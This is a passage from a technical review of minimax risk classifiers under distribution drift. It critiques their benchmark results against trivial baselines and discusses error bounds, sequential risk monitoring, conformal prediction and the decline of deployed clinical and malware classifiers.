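On German credit, where the AMRC had its largest lead over its rivals, it did no better than calling every borrower a good risk. The ten rivals had errors of 37% to 43%, so they would all have done better by ignoring the features. On the card payments, the AMRC's error of 0.17% matches that of a detector that never reports fraud. The AMRC may have caught some frauds and raised about as many false alarms, but we can't tell from the overall error. The result on flight delays is more encouraging, with an error 5 percentage points lower than that of always predicting the same class, on more than half a million cases.

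The German credit dataset is a strange test of drift because its records have no dates. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out that if every case is equally likely to appear at any time, there is no drift, and discarding old data does not help.

Comparison with the constant rule also casts doubt on the shared-gain experiment, which Álvarez and colleagues used to show that separate rates of change for each component improve accuracy. Separate gains were more accurate than a shared gain on all 12 streams. But on all five streams in the table above, the shared-gain version's error is within 0.3 points of the constant rule's, so that version seems to have almost entirely stopped using the features.

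The description of the shared gain suggests a reason. In the full method, a case updates only the averages of its own class, because the gains for the other classes are zero. The shared version applies the average gain to every component. A class's block of Φ is all zeros when a case belongs to another class, so each such case pulls that class's averages towards zero. The estimates settle near the class average multiplied by the class prior. The method then multiplies by the prior again, which gives the more common class far too much weight. If the experiment followed this description, it compared a working filter with a broken one, so it can't show how much the separate rates contribute.

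### Labels that come in runs

Another simple baseline is to repeat the previous label. On the half-hourly electricity record, this is right 85% of the time, but it would be right only 51% of the time if the labels were independent. Žliobaitė used the difference to show how a useless method can appear to adapt well. A learner could ignore the features, predict the most common label since its last restart, and restart at random, regardless of drift. If it never restarts, it always predicts DOWN and is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as it restarts more often, reaching 85% when it restarts after every case.

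In the same test, only two adaptive classifiers did better than repeating the last label, with accuracies of 88.6% and 86.7%. In a similar comparison in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, a naive Bayes classifier with drift detection scored 81.2%, also below this baseline. The paper reports the same problem in Covertype, a record of forest types, and in the poker data. AMRC's 21.9% error on the poker stream in the 2022 tests is therefore hard to judge without this baseline.

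The 85% doesn't apply directly to the 2022 electricity result, because Álvarez and colleagues used only the cases at midnight and noon, so neighbouring cases are 12 hours apart instead of half an hour. But Žliobaitė also found that the dependence between labels peaks every 24 hours, so the natural baseline for the twice-daily stream is to predict the label from the same hour on the previous day. Nobody has compared the AMRC's error of 33.9% with the error of that baseline.

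The electricity record remains popular. *AIBL* (2026), which describes a learning method based on stored examples, uses it as an online test and notes that the record has no markers to show when drift occurred.

### Checking the bound by counting mistakes

The only way to check the guarantee on recorded data is to use the theorem on total mistakes, comparing the number of mistakes with the sum of the reported bounds plus an allowance for chance. At 95% confidence, the allowance per case is √(2 log(20)/T).

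| Stream | Cases | Allowance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 503 | 10.9 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Usenet1 | 1,500 | 6.3 |
| Credit card | 284,806 | 0.46 |
| Airlines | 539,383 | 0.33 |
| Poker | 829,201 | 0.27 |

Álvarez and colleagues plotted this comparison for two of the 12 streams, German credit and Usenet1, and concluded that the bounds "can offer accurate estimates for the classification error". Both streams are short, so the test is weak. On German credit, bounds that were 5 points too low throughout would usually pass, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases. The test is even weaker early in the stream, because the allowance after 100 cases is 24 points.

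The same shortfall would be clear on the airline or poker data. Those streams could have tested the average bound strictly, but the allowance assumes that R(h_t) captures any dependence between successive cases, and runs of the same label make that doubtful. On the card payments, even the small allowance is almost three times the measured error.

The plotted bounds also set α to zero, which assumes that the margins cover the estimation gap. A number of mistakes well above the limit would be evidence against that assumption or against the independence of the cases. A number below the limit doesn't confirm the assumption, because the total can stay below the limit even when some of the bounds are too low.

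The AMRC experiments support the accuracy of the deterministic rule, which ranked best, but the guarantee of the randomised rule. The error bound given for the deterministic rule in 2022 is twice the randomised rule's. On the nine two-class streams other than credit card payments, the randomised AMRC had errors of 27.7% or more. Apart from chance variation, a valid bound for it must average at least that much, so the doubled bound would be at least about 55%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing. The doubled bound could be useful only on Shuttle, poker and the card payments.

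### Sequences of tasks with few samples

The later papers divide the data into batches, called tasks, and measure how well a classifier performs with few labelled cases from each, when information from neighbouring tasks should help most. In 2023, Álvarez and colleagues tested the method, under the name incremental MRC (IMRC), on 12 sequences, including American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, photographs of sports from different years, and handwritten digits rotated by an increasing angle. A pretrained neural network supplied the features for most of the image data.

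They compared it with seven existing methods, four from continual learning and three designed for drift, and repeated each test 50 times. The table gives errors in percent for 10 and 150 labelled cases per batch. The rival in each column is the existing method with the lowest error in that column.

| Sequence | Batches | IMRC, 10 cases | Best rival, 10 | IMRC, 150 cases | Best rival, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
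| Yearbook portraits | 126 | 13 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Noisy images | 10 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| DomainNet (photos to sketches) | 6 | 34 | 32 | 27 | 28 |
| UTKFaces | 94 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotated digits | 60 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 27 |
| CLEAR (sports photographs) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Power supply | 99 | 30 | 36 | 24 | 30 |
| Usenet1 | 5 | 32 | 39 | 29 | 29 |
| Usenet2 | 5 | 33 | 33 | 31 | 26 |
| German credit | 3 | 34 | 33 | 28 | 25 |
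| Spam | 20 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Covertype | 1,936 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The IMRC had the lowest error or tied for it on ten sequences with 10 cases per batch, and on eight with 150. This comparison is demanding because the best rival differs between sequences, and no single rival is close to it on all of them. But many of the IMRC's leads are within the variation between runs. On the portraits with 10 cases per batch, for example, its error was 13%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best rival's was 14%. On German credit, its error of 34% is again worse than that from labeling every applicant a good risk.

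The experiments also support the idea behind the effective-sample-size theorem. On the portraits, an IMRC that used 100 batches of 10 cases did much better than one that learned from 100 cases of a single batch. In the 2025 paper, three batches of 40 portraits each gave about the same error as 70 portraits from one batch, so the 80 portraits in the two neighbouring batches added about 30 effective cases.

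A classifier trained on all the data pooled together needed seven batches of 40 portraits to match the MRC method's performance with three. In a related test on classifying a single target batch, with 50 cases per batch, the pooled classifier's error rose as more batches arrived, so treating old data as current can make a classifier worse.

None of the 2023 experiments tested the reported bound. In 2025, Álvarez and colleagues again compared only errors on the recorded data, so neither paper reports how often the bound held on that data.

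### Results and a control from 2025

The 2025 drift tests use past batches to classify the next one before any of its labels arrive. The classifier can't repeat the previous label, so runs of the same label give it no easy advantage. Each electricity batch covers 300 half-hours, or about six days. The table compares the MRC method with Condor and two other drift methods: DriftSurf, which starts a new model when it detects a change, and AUE, which keeps updating a weighted group of classifiers. Each cell gives the percentage error with 10 and 100 labelled cases per batch.

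| Data | MRC method | Condor | DriftSurf | AUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.59 / 0.59 | 1.11 / 1.12 | 1.08 / 0.96 | 1.06 / 1.05 |
| Electricity | 38.8 / 38.3 | 38.9 / 40.1 | 42.9 / 43.7 | 42.4 / 43.3 |
| Airlines | 39.1 / 38.7 | 43.3 / 43.4 | 44.4 / 45.7 | 44.5 / 45.7 |
| USPS digits | 40.6 / 34.7 | 48.5 / 48.0 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 43.6 / 38.8 |
| Spam | 26.2 / 20.8 | 24.7 / 26.3 | 33.7 / 32.2 | 27.4 / 29.7 |
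| Power supply | 40.3 / 29.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 | 46.3 / 43.3 | 46.3 / 43.3 |

With 100 cases, the MRC method had the lowest error on all six data sets. With 10 cases, it had the lowest error on three, including electricity, where its lead was less than 0.1 percentage points. Always predicting DOWN on the electricity data gives an error of 42%, so using the features lowered the MRC method's error by about 4 points but did not lower the error of DriftSurf or AUE.

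The fraud result is puzzling. About 1.1% of the applications in that data set are fraudulent, which is close to the error rates of all three competing methods. The MRC method had about half that error, although with 10 cases per batch, only about one batch in nine would contain a fraud. Using ten times as many labels made no difference. Separate error rates for fraudulent and honest applications would help to explain this, but the paper gives only the overall error rate.

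The 2025 paper tests continual learning on two versions of the digits data. One rotates the images by a steadily growing angle. The other, a control, picks each batch's angle at random, so neighbouring batches are no more alike than distant ones. The table compares the MRC method with GEM and with MER, which mixes stored examples into each new batch.

| Angle of rotation | Cases per batch | MRC method | MER | GEM |
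|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Growing | 100 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| Random | 10 | 44.1 | 19.3 | 37.4 |
| Random | 100 | 24.7 | 18.3 | 26.0 |

The MRC method had a clear lead with 100 cases when the angle grew steadily, but MER was much better when the angles were random, by 25 points with 10 cases. So MRC's advantage depends on neighbouring batches being alike, as its theory requires. Using it is risky when this is uncertain, because it can do much worse than its rivals if the assumption is wrong.

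The 2025 results are harder to reconcile with those of 2023. On the sports photographs with 10 cases per batch, MER's error was 10% in the 2023 paper and 21% in the 2025 paper. On DomainNet, the error of EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier batches, fell from 75% to 50%. The MRC method's error changed by less than one percentage point in each case. Both papers used the same number of batches and ran the competing methods with their default settings. The large changes for MER and EWC suggest that the competing methods' errors depend heavily on details of the set-up, so some of the MRC method's leads may too.

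The three researchers who developed the method also wrote all three papers, and there is no well-known independent replication. Their code is public, which would make a replication easier. The faults described earlier are in the MRCpy library, but the 2022 experiments have their own code, so a replication could also show whether those faults affected the published results.

Better data for such a test already exist. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* introduced 11 data sets from an optical sensor that records the flight of disease-carrying insects, with controlled changes whose type and timing are known. None of the three MRC papers used them. If a fixed rule had an error of 30%, its share of mistakes over a stable stretch of 10,000 independent cases would measure that error to within about 1 percentage point. A researcher could then compare the reported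 bound with the error itself before and after each change.

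## Accuracy lost in deployed classifiers and the use of a bound there

The published MRC experiments replay stored data, so the best evidence of how accuracy declines after deployment comes from other classifiers. Three recent studies tracked such declines over several years or across several systems.

### A hospital risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called CAN to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. It classifies patients with the top 10% of scores as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate the scores for every December from 2016 to 2020, then compared them with the outcomes. The study covers 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million patients.

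The share of high-risk patients who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. It did not decline significantly up to the 2018 scores. Most of the drop came with the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes occurred in the first months of the pandemic.

Both the priors and the class-conditional distributions changed. The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. If the score had still identified 48% of these patients, that change alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.4%, so it explains nearly all of the decline. But 19 features also had large shifts, many because the pandemic changed how often patients visited clinics or had laboratory tests. The change in the prior could move a feature's average by at most 0.05 standard deviations, below the study's threshold of 0.1 for a large shift, so it cannot account for these shifts. True labels took 90 days to arrive.

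False positives rose from 8.17% to 8.57% of all patients and false negatives fell from 1.94% to 1.54%, so the overall error was 10.11% in both years. Even a perfect bound on the error probability would not have revealed the rise in false positives. An operator who worries about false positives needs a bound on errors within each class, or among the flagged patients.

The choice of measure can also exaggerate a decline. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a classifier whose precision-recall score fell from 0.881 over its first month to 0.777 over a year. The share of denied claims fell from 45% to 33% over the same windows, which by itself lowers that score. The AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, doesn't depend on the share of positive cases, and it fell by only 0.035.

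### Malware that stops looking like malware

Security classifiers can decline much faster. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later apps. The table gives average results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The last two columns apply its error rates to two possible class mixes.

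| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Error if 50% are malware | Error if 10% are malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 26.2% | 6.7% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 7.6% |

A fixed rule's error within a class doesn't depend on the priors, so the class-conditional distribution of malware must have changed. The study can't show how the priors moved in the real world, because the researchers chose the mix. They aimed for 50,000 apps of each kind per year but found too little malware in some years. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that the priors do fluctuate from batch to batch in EMBER, a widely used malware data set.

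*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset from an overlapping team, suggests that richer features don't prevent the decline. It covers the code features of 858,859 apps, their behaviour when run in isolation, and the pattern of calls between their functions. LightGBM's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 92% to 36% with code features, from 85% to 25% with behaviour and from 92% to 30% with call patterns. The best combination of these features fell from 93% to 48%.

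In both collections the labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. An app is labeled malware if at least four programs flag it and harmless if none does, and the researchers discard the rest. Experts often have to label new samples to retrain a detector and keep it current, which *Trident* (2026) describes as costly and time-consuming.

### Four clinical systems over two years

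In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unchanged AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The table compares their performance before deployment with their performance from the seventh month onward. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

| System | Outcome share | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label delay |
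|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 8.7–9.1% | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 6.4–7.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 14.2–14.8% | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk estimated from scans | 11.5–12.0% | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The priors hardly moved, and a change in priors alone can't lower the AUROC, so the class-conditional distributions must have changed in at least the three systems with clear declines. Missing inputs were the strongest correlate of worsening calibration in the first two systems. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when the model ran. These are associations at a single organisation, and the study reports no overall error rates to compare with a bound.

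A classifier that loses little accuracy over time can still be less accurate than one that loses more. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image models on the yearbook portraits. A small, simple network lost the least accuracy over time (7.1%) but was right on only 62.3% of future portraits, while a larger one lost 9.2% and was right on 70.6%. Worst-case training can involve the same trade-off. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which tested clinical models, the maximin model declined the least of the methods compared over eight years (1.8%) but had the lowest worst-case AUROC (0.731).

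### Acting when the bound crosses a limit

An operator could use the reported bound, R(U_t), to decide when a classifier may act alone. The operator sets a limit at the highest tolerable error and checks the bound before each case. If the bound is below the limit, the classifier classifies the case without review. Once the bound crosses the limit, the operator retrains the classifier or hands the cases to people. If the uncertainty set contains the true distribution at every step, the error probability never exceeds the limit while the classifier acts alone.

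A rising bound can warn of drift before a classifier makes any mistakes. Suppose x can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, class 1 always has x = 3, and class 2 always has x = −3. With exact averages, the reported bound is zero. If class 1 then moves to x = 1 and class 2 to x = −1, the bound rises to 33%, although a deterministic rule that classifies by the sign of x is still always right. Counting that rule's mistakes would not reveal the drift until some cases crossed zero. If the drift stopped at 1 and −1, the warning would have been a false alarm for that rule.

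The term λᵀ|μ| is the part of the bound due to uncertainty about the averages, and more labels can reduce it. The rest reflects how well the features separate the classes. In the two-point example, a bound of 35% might consist of 20% plus an uncertainty term of 15 points, in which case fresh labels are the remedy. If it consists of 32% plus 3 points, retraining on the same features will not help much, and the cases should go to people or the classifier needs better features.

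The usual alternative is to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits through a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Without retraining, the model was right 83.0% of the time. Accuracy was 85.9% with retraining every six months and 85.7% with retraining every three. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, so retraining only when drift was detected might have achieved the same accuracy with fewer updates.

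This use of MRC bounds currently has three weaknesses. First, a loose bound can keep a good classifier out of use. With a limit of 10%, the earlier cats-and-dogs classifier would never run, even though its error is 1%. Second, a deterministic rule's error is only guaranteed to be at most twice the reported bound, so the bound must stay below half the limit. Third, the bound can remain too low for many batches after a sudden change in the distribution, so the limit protects mainly against gradual drift.

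### Using mistakes to test the bound

The total-mistakes bound of Álvarez and colleagues also works in reverse, as a test of the reported bounds. Suppose they average 0.20 over 1,000 cases. If they are all valid, then with probability at least 95% the number of mistakes is at most

200 + √(2 × 1,000 × log 20) ≈ 277.

More than 277 mistakes is evidence, at the 5% significance level, that the reported bounds were too low. The test does not require a model of drift, because it compares only the bounds and the mistakes.

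The test is weak in this form, but the operator can strengthen it. The table shows how likely three versions are to detect that bounds of 0.20 are too low when the true error is 0.25 throughout.

| Version | Condition on the bounds | Mistakes needed | Chance of exposing a 25% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | Average of 0.20 | 278 | 2% |
| Sharper Azuma inequality | Average of 0.20 | 239 | 80% |
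| Exact binomial calculation | Each at most 0.20 | 222 | 98% |

The binomial version works because, if each case has at most a 20% chance of a mistake given the past, a high number of mistakes is no more likely than in 1,000 independent draws with a 20% chance of a mistake each.

A failed check also shows roughly how far off the bounds were. With 300 mistakes, the sharper inequality implies that the average error was at least 26%, so the bounds were at least 6 percentage points too low on average. Adding 6 points to future bounds would be sensible, but it wouldn't guarantee that they hold, because the shortfall may grow.

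Hospitals could run this check during a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees the predictions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends such a trial. An operator could require the bounds to pass the check before the model influences any decision.

### Sequential tests of the risk

The counts above assume that the number of cases was fixed in advance, but most operators want to check every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed a test for that purpose in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. When they instead recalculated an ordinary 90% confidence limit as data arrived, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

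The test uses old labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error. With 1,000 such cases in one simulation, this limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. As new labels arrive, the test updates a lower limit on the error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of any false alarm is at most δ, however long monitoring lasts. An operator can also replace the original error with a fixed limit, such as 20%.

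The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but the distribution may change at every step. With a tolerance of 10 points, the test raised no alarm for most distortions of handwritten digits. It raised one consistently only when the digits had been moved off-centre, the distortion that harmed the classifier's performance most.

Under drift, the test uses the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. If the error is 20% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 40%, the average doesn't reach 25% for another 3,333 cases. Starting a new test at every step solves this, but guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. Limiting false alarms to an average of one per 10,000 cases requires a δ of 0.0001, which makes each test slower to detect a change.

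An alarm is strong evidence that the error has risen, but the absence of an alarm doesn't mean the error is low, since there may be too few labels to trigger one. An MRC bound complements the alarm because it puts a ceiling on the current error, provided its margins are wide enough.

Newer tests try to reduce the need for labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with predicted ones and still controls the false-alarm rate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how many new cases have a predicted error above a threshold, without needing their true labels. This method works only if the predicted errors remain informative after the shift, and they would not in the earlier example of the market where demand stopped predicting the price.

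### Conformal prediction under drift

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label. The set is meant to include the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The ordinary version assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed that assumption with adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the size of the sets after each case.

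*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule. Let a be the target miss rate, a_t the rate the method currently aims for, and m_t equal to 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. Then

a_{t+1} = a_t + g (a − m_t),

where g is the step size. A miss lowers a_t, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it slightly.

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If a_t falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it can't miss and a_t rises again. If a_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and a_t falls. So a_t always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up the updates shows that, with a target of 10% and a_1 = a, the average miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most

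(0.9 + g) / (gT).

*CAS* (2026) notes that this requires no assumption about how the distribution shifts. But it can take a long time to become useful. With a step size g of 0.005, the difference can be 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 reduces the first figure to 1.9 points, but makes the sets change size more erratically.

In a two-class problem, a set with both labels leaves the decision to a person. If single-label answers are wrong 20% of the time, the method can meet a 10% error target by giving one label in half of the cases and both in the rest. If drift raises the single-label error to 30%, the method can give one label in only a third of cases. The guarantee still holds, but people must decide two-thirds of the cases instead of half. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so many misses in a bad week can be offset by needlessly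 large sets later.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses the slow recovery by updating past predictions as well as the current model. In one simulation of numerical predictions with a 90% coverage target, its intervals contained the true value 90.5% of the time and had an average width of 2.9. Four methods without this adjustment covered the true value 91% to 96% of the time, with widths from 3.9 to 6.3. The quick recovery was observed in experiments, and the guarantee does not cover it. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much prediction error the coverage requirement adds.

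Other successors offer stronger guarantees under stricter conditions. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that, with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, ordinary conformal prediction has a 48% chance of producing sets whose true miss rate is above 10%. Their method keeps the miss rate below the target at all sample sizes simultaneously, with a probability the user chooses. But it requires independent cases from one distribution, or a shift whose effect on each case's probability is already known.

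*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) covers losses that can rise or fall as the prediction sets grow, as in object detection. With 10,000 independent cases and 100 candidate settings, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 1.8 points. The extension to shifting distributions reweights the old cases, so neither it nor the original method gives a guarantee when the drift is unknown.

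### Late and missing labels

The adaptive MRC of Álvarez and colleagues receives each true label before it predicts the next one. None of the three studies of deployed classifiers describes a setting where labels arrive that soon. An operator can allow for late labels by projecting the filter forward, which widens the margins with every unlabelled batch.

In the earlier batch example, the filter has about 1,051 effective samples and the averages typically move by 0.01 per batch. With margins wide enough for 95% confidence, the two-point classifier's bound for the next batch is 29.6%. If the batches are weekly and the labels take 13 weeks, as they would for a 90-day outcome, the bound is 34%. With a limit of 35%, the classifier would have to stop at the seventeenth batch after the last labelled one, even if nothing had gone wrong. Stopping is reasonable because nobody knows how well the classifier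 is doing after so long without labels. However, the calculation assumes that the averages keep drifting as they did before.

Counting mistakes requires no such assumption. Late labels delay the result but don't invalidate it, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can also use delayed batches. If labels are missing, the operator can count mistakes in a random sample of cases and compare the count with the bounds for those cases. If labels are missing for reasons connected with the outcome, the operator can instead take the cautious approach of assuming that every unlabelled case was classified correctly. If the recorded mistakes still exceed the limit for all cases, the bounds were too low.

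A classifier's own predictions can't replace the missing labels in this check, because the measured error would always be zero. They can be useful for training, though. *ADAPT* (2025) uses them to update malware detectors and relies on drift being gradual, but warns that a naive version of this method can make accuracy worse.

Some warning signs can be detected without labels. In the study by Kopanitsa, missing inputs and late data increased before or alongside the loss of calibration, while the outcomes for two of the systems could take a month or more to arrive. Such signs can prompt an operator to investigate, but they don't measure the error rate.

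### When an attacker chooses the next distribution

Malware authors react to the classifier. According to *Trident*, they often submit early versions of their malware to public detection services, study the results, and change the code until no detector flags it. The next distribution therefore depends on everything that has happened so far.

The counting argument still holds when an attacker chooses the distribution, because Azuma's inequality applies if R(h_t) is defined as the probability of a mistake given the entire past, including the attacker's latest choice. The attacker may know the classifier's weights, as long as the random draws of a randomised rule stay secret until the attacker has acted. The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference also holds, because its proof works for any sequence of cases, but an attacker can force the method to return sets too large to be useful.

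An attacker can violate the tracking filter's assumption that changes average zero and don't depend on the past, by pushing every feature in the most harmful direction. Suppose a classifier has 100 features with weights of 0.01, and each feature's average moves by 0.01 in a step. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel and typically shift the bound on the error by 0.1 percentage points, but an attacker who chooses the directions can raise it by 1 point every step. Margins based on past movements can therefore be far too narrow as soon as an attack begins.

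Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* that users often can't verify drift models and that these models can add more noise than information. Their alternative runs several copies of a classifier, each trained on a different stretch of recent data, and relies on those that have performed best lately. It still assumes that the distribution stays the same in most rounds, which a persistent attacker can violate, and it doesn't give the user a bound on the current error.

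Attackers can also corrupt the labels. An app that fools every antivirus program is labeled harmless, so a classifier that lets it through is scored as correct. The true number of errors is therefore probably higher than the measured number. A high measured count is still evidence against the bounds, but a low one is much weaker evidence that they hold, at least until antivirus programs can detect these apps and someone recounts the errors.
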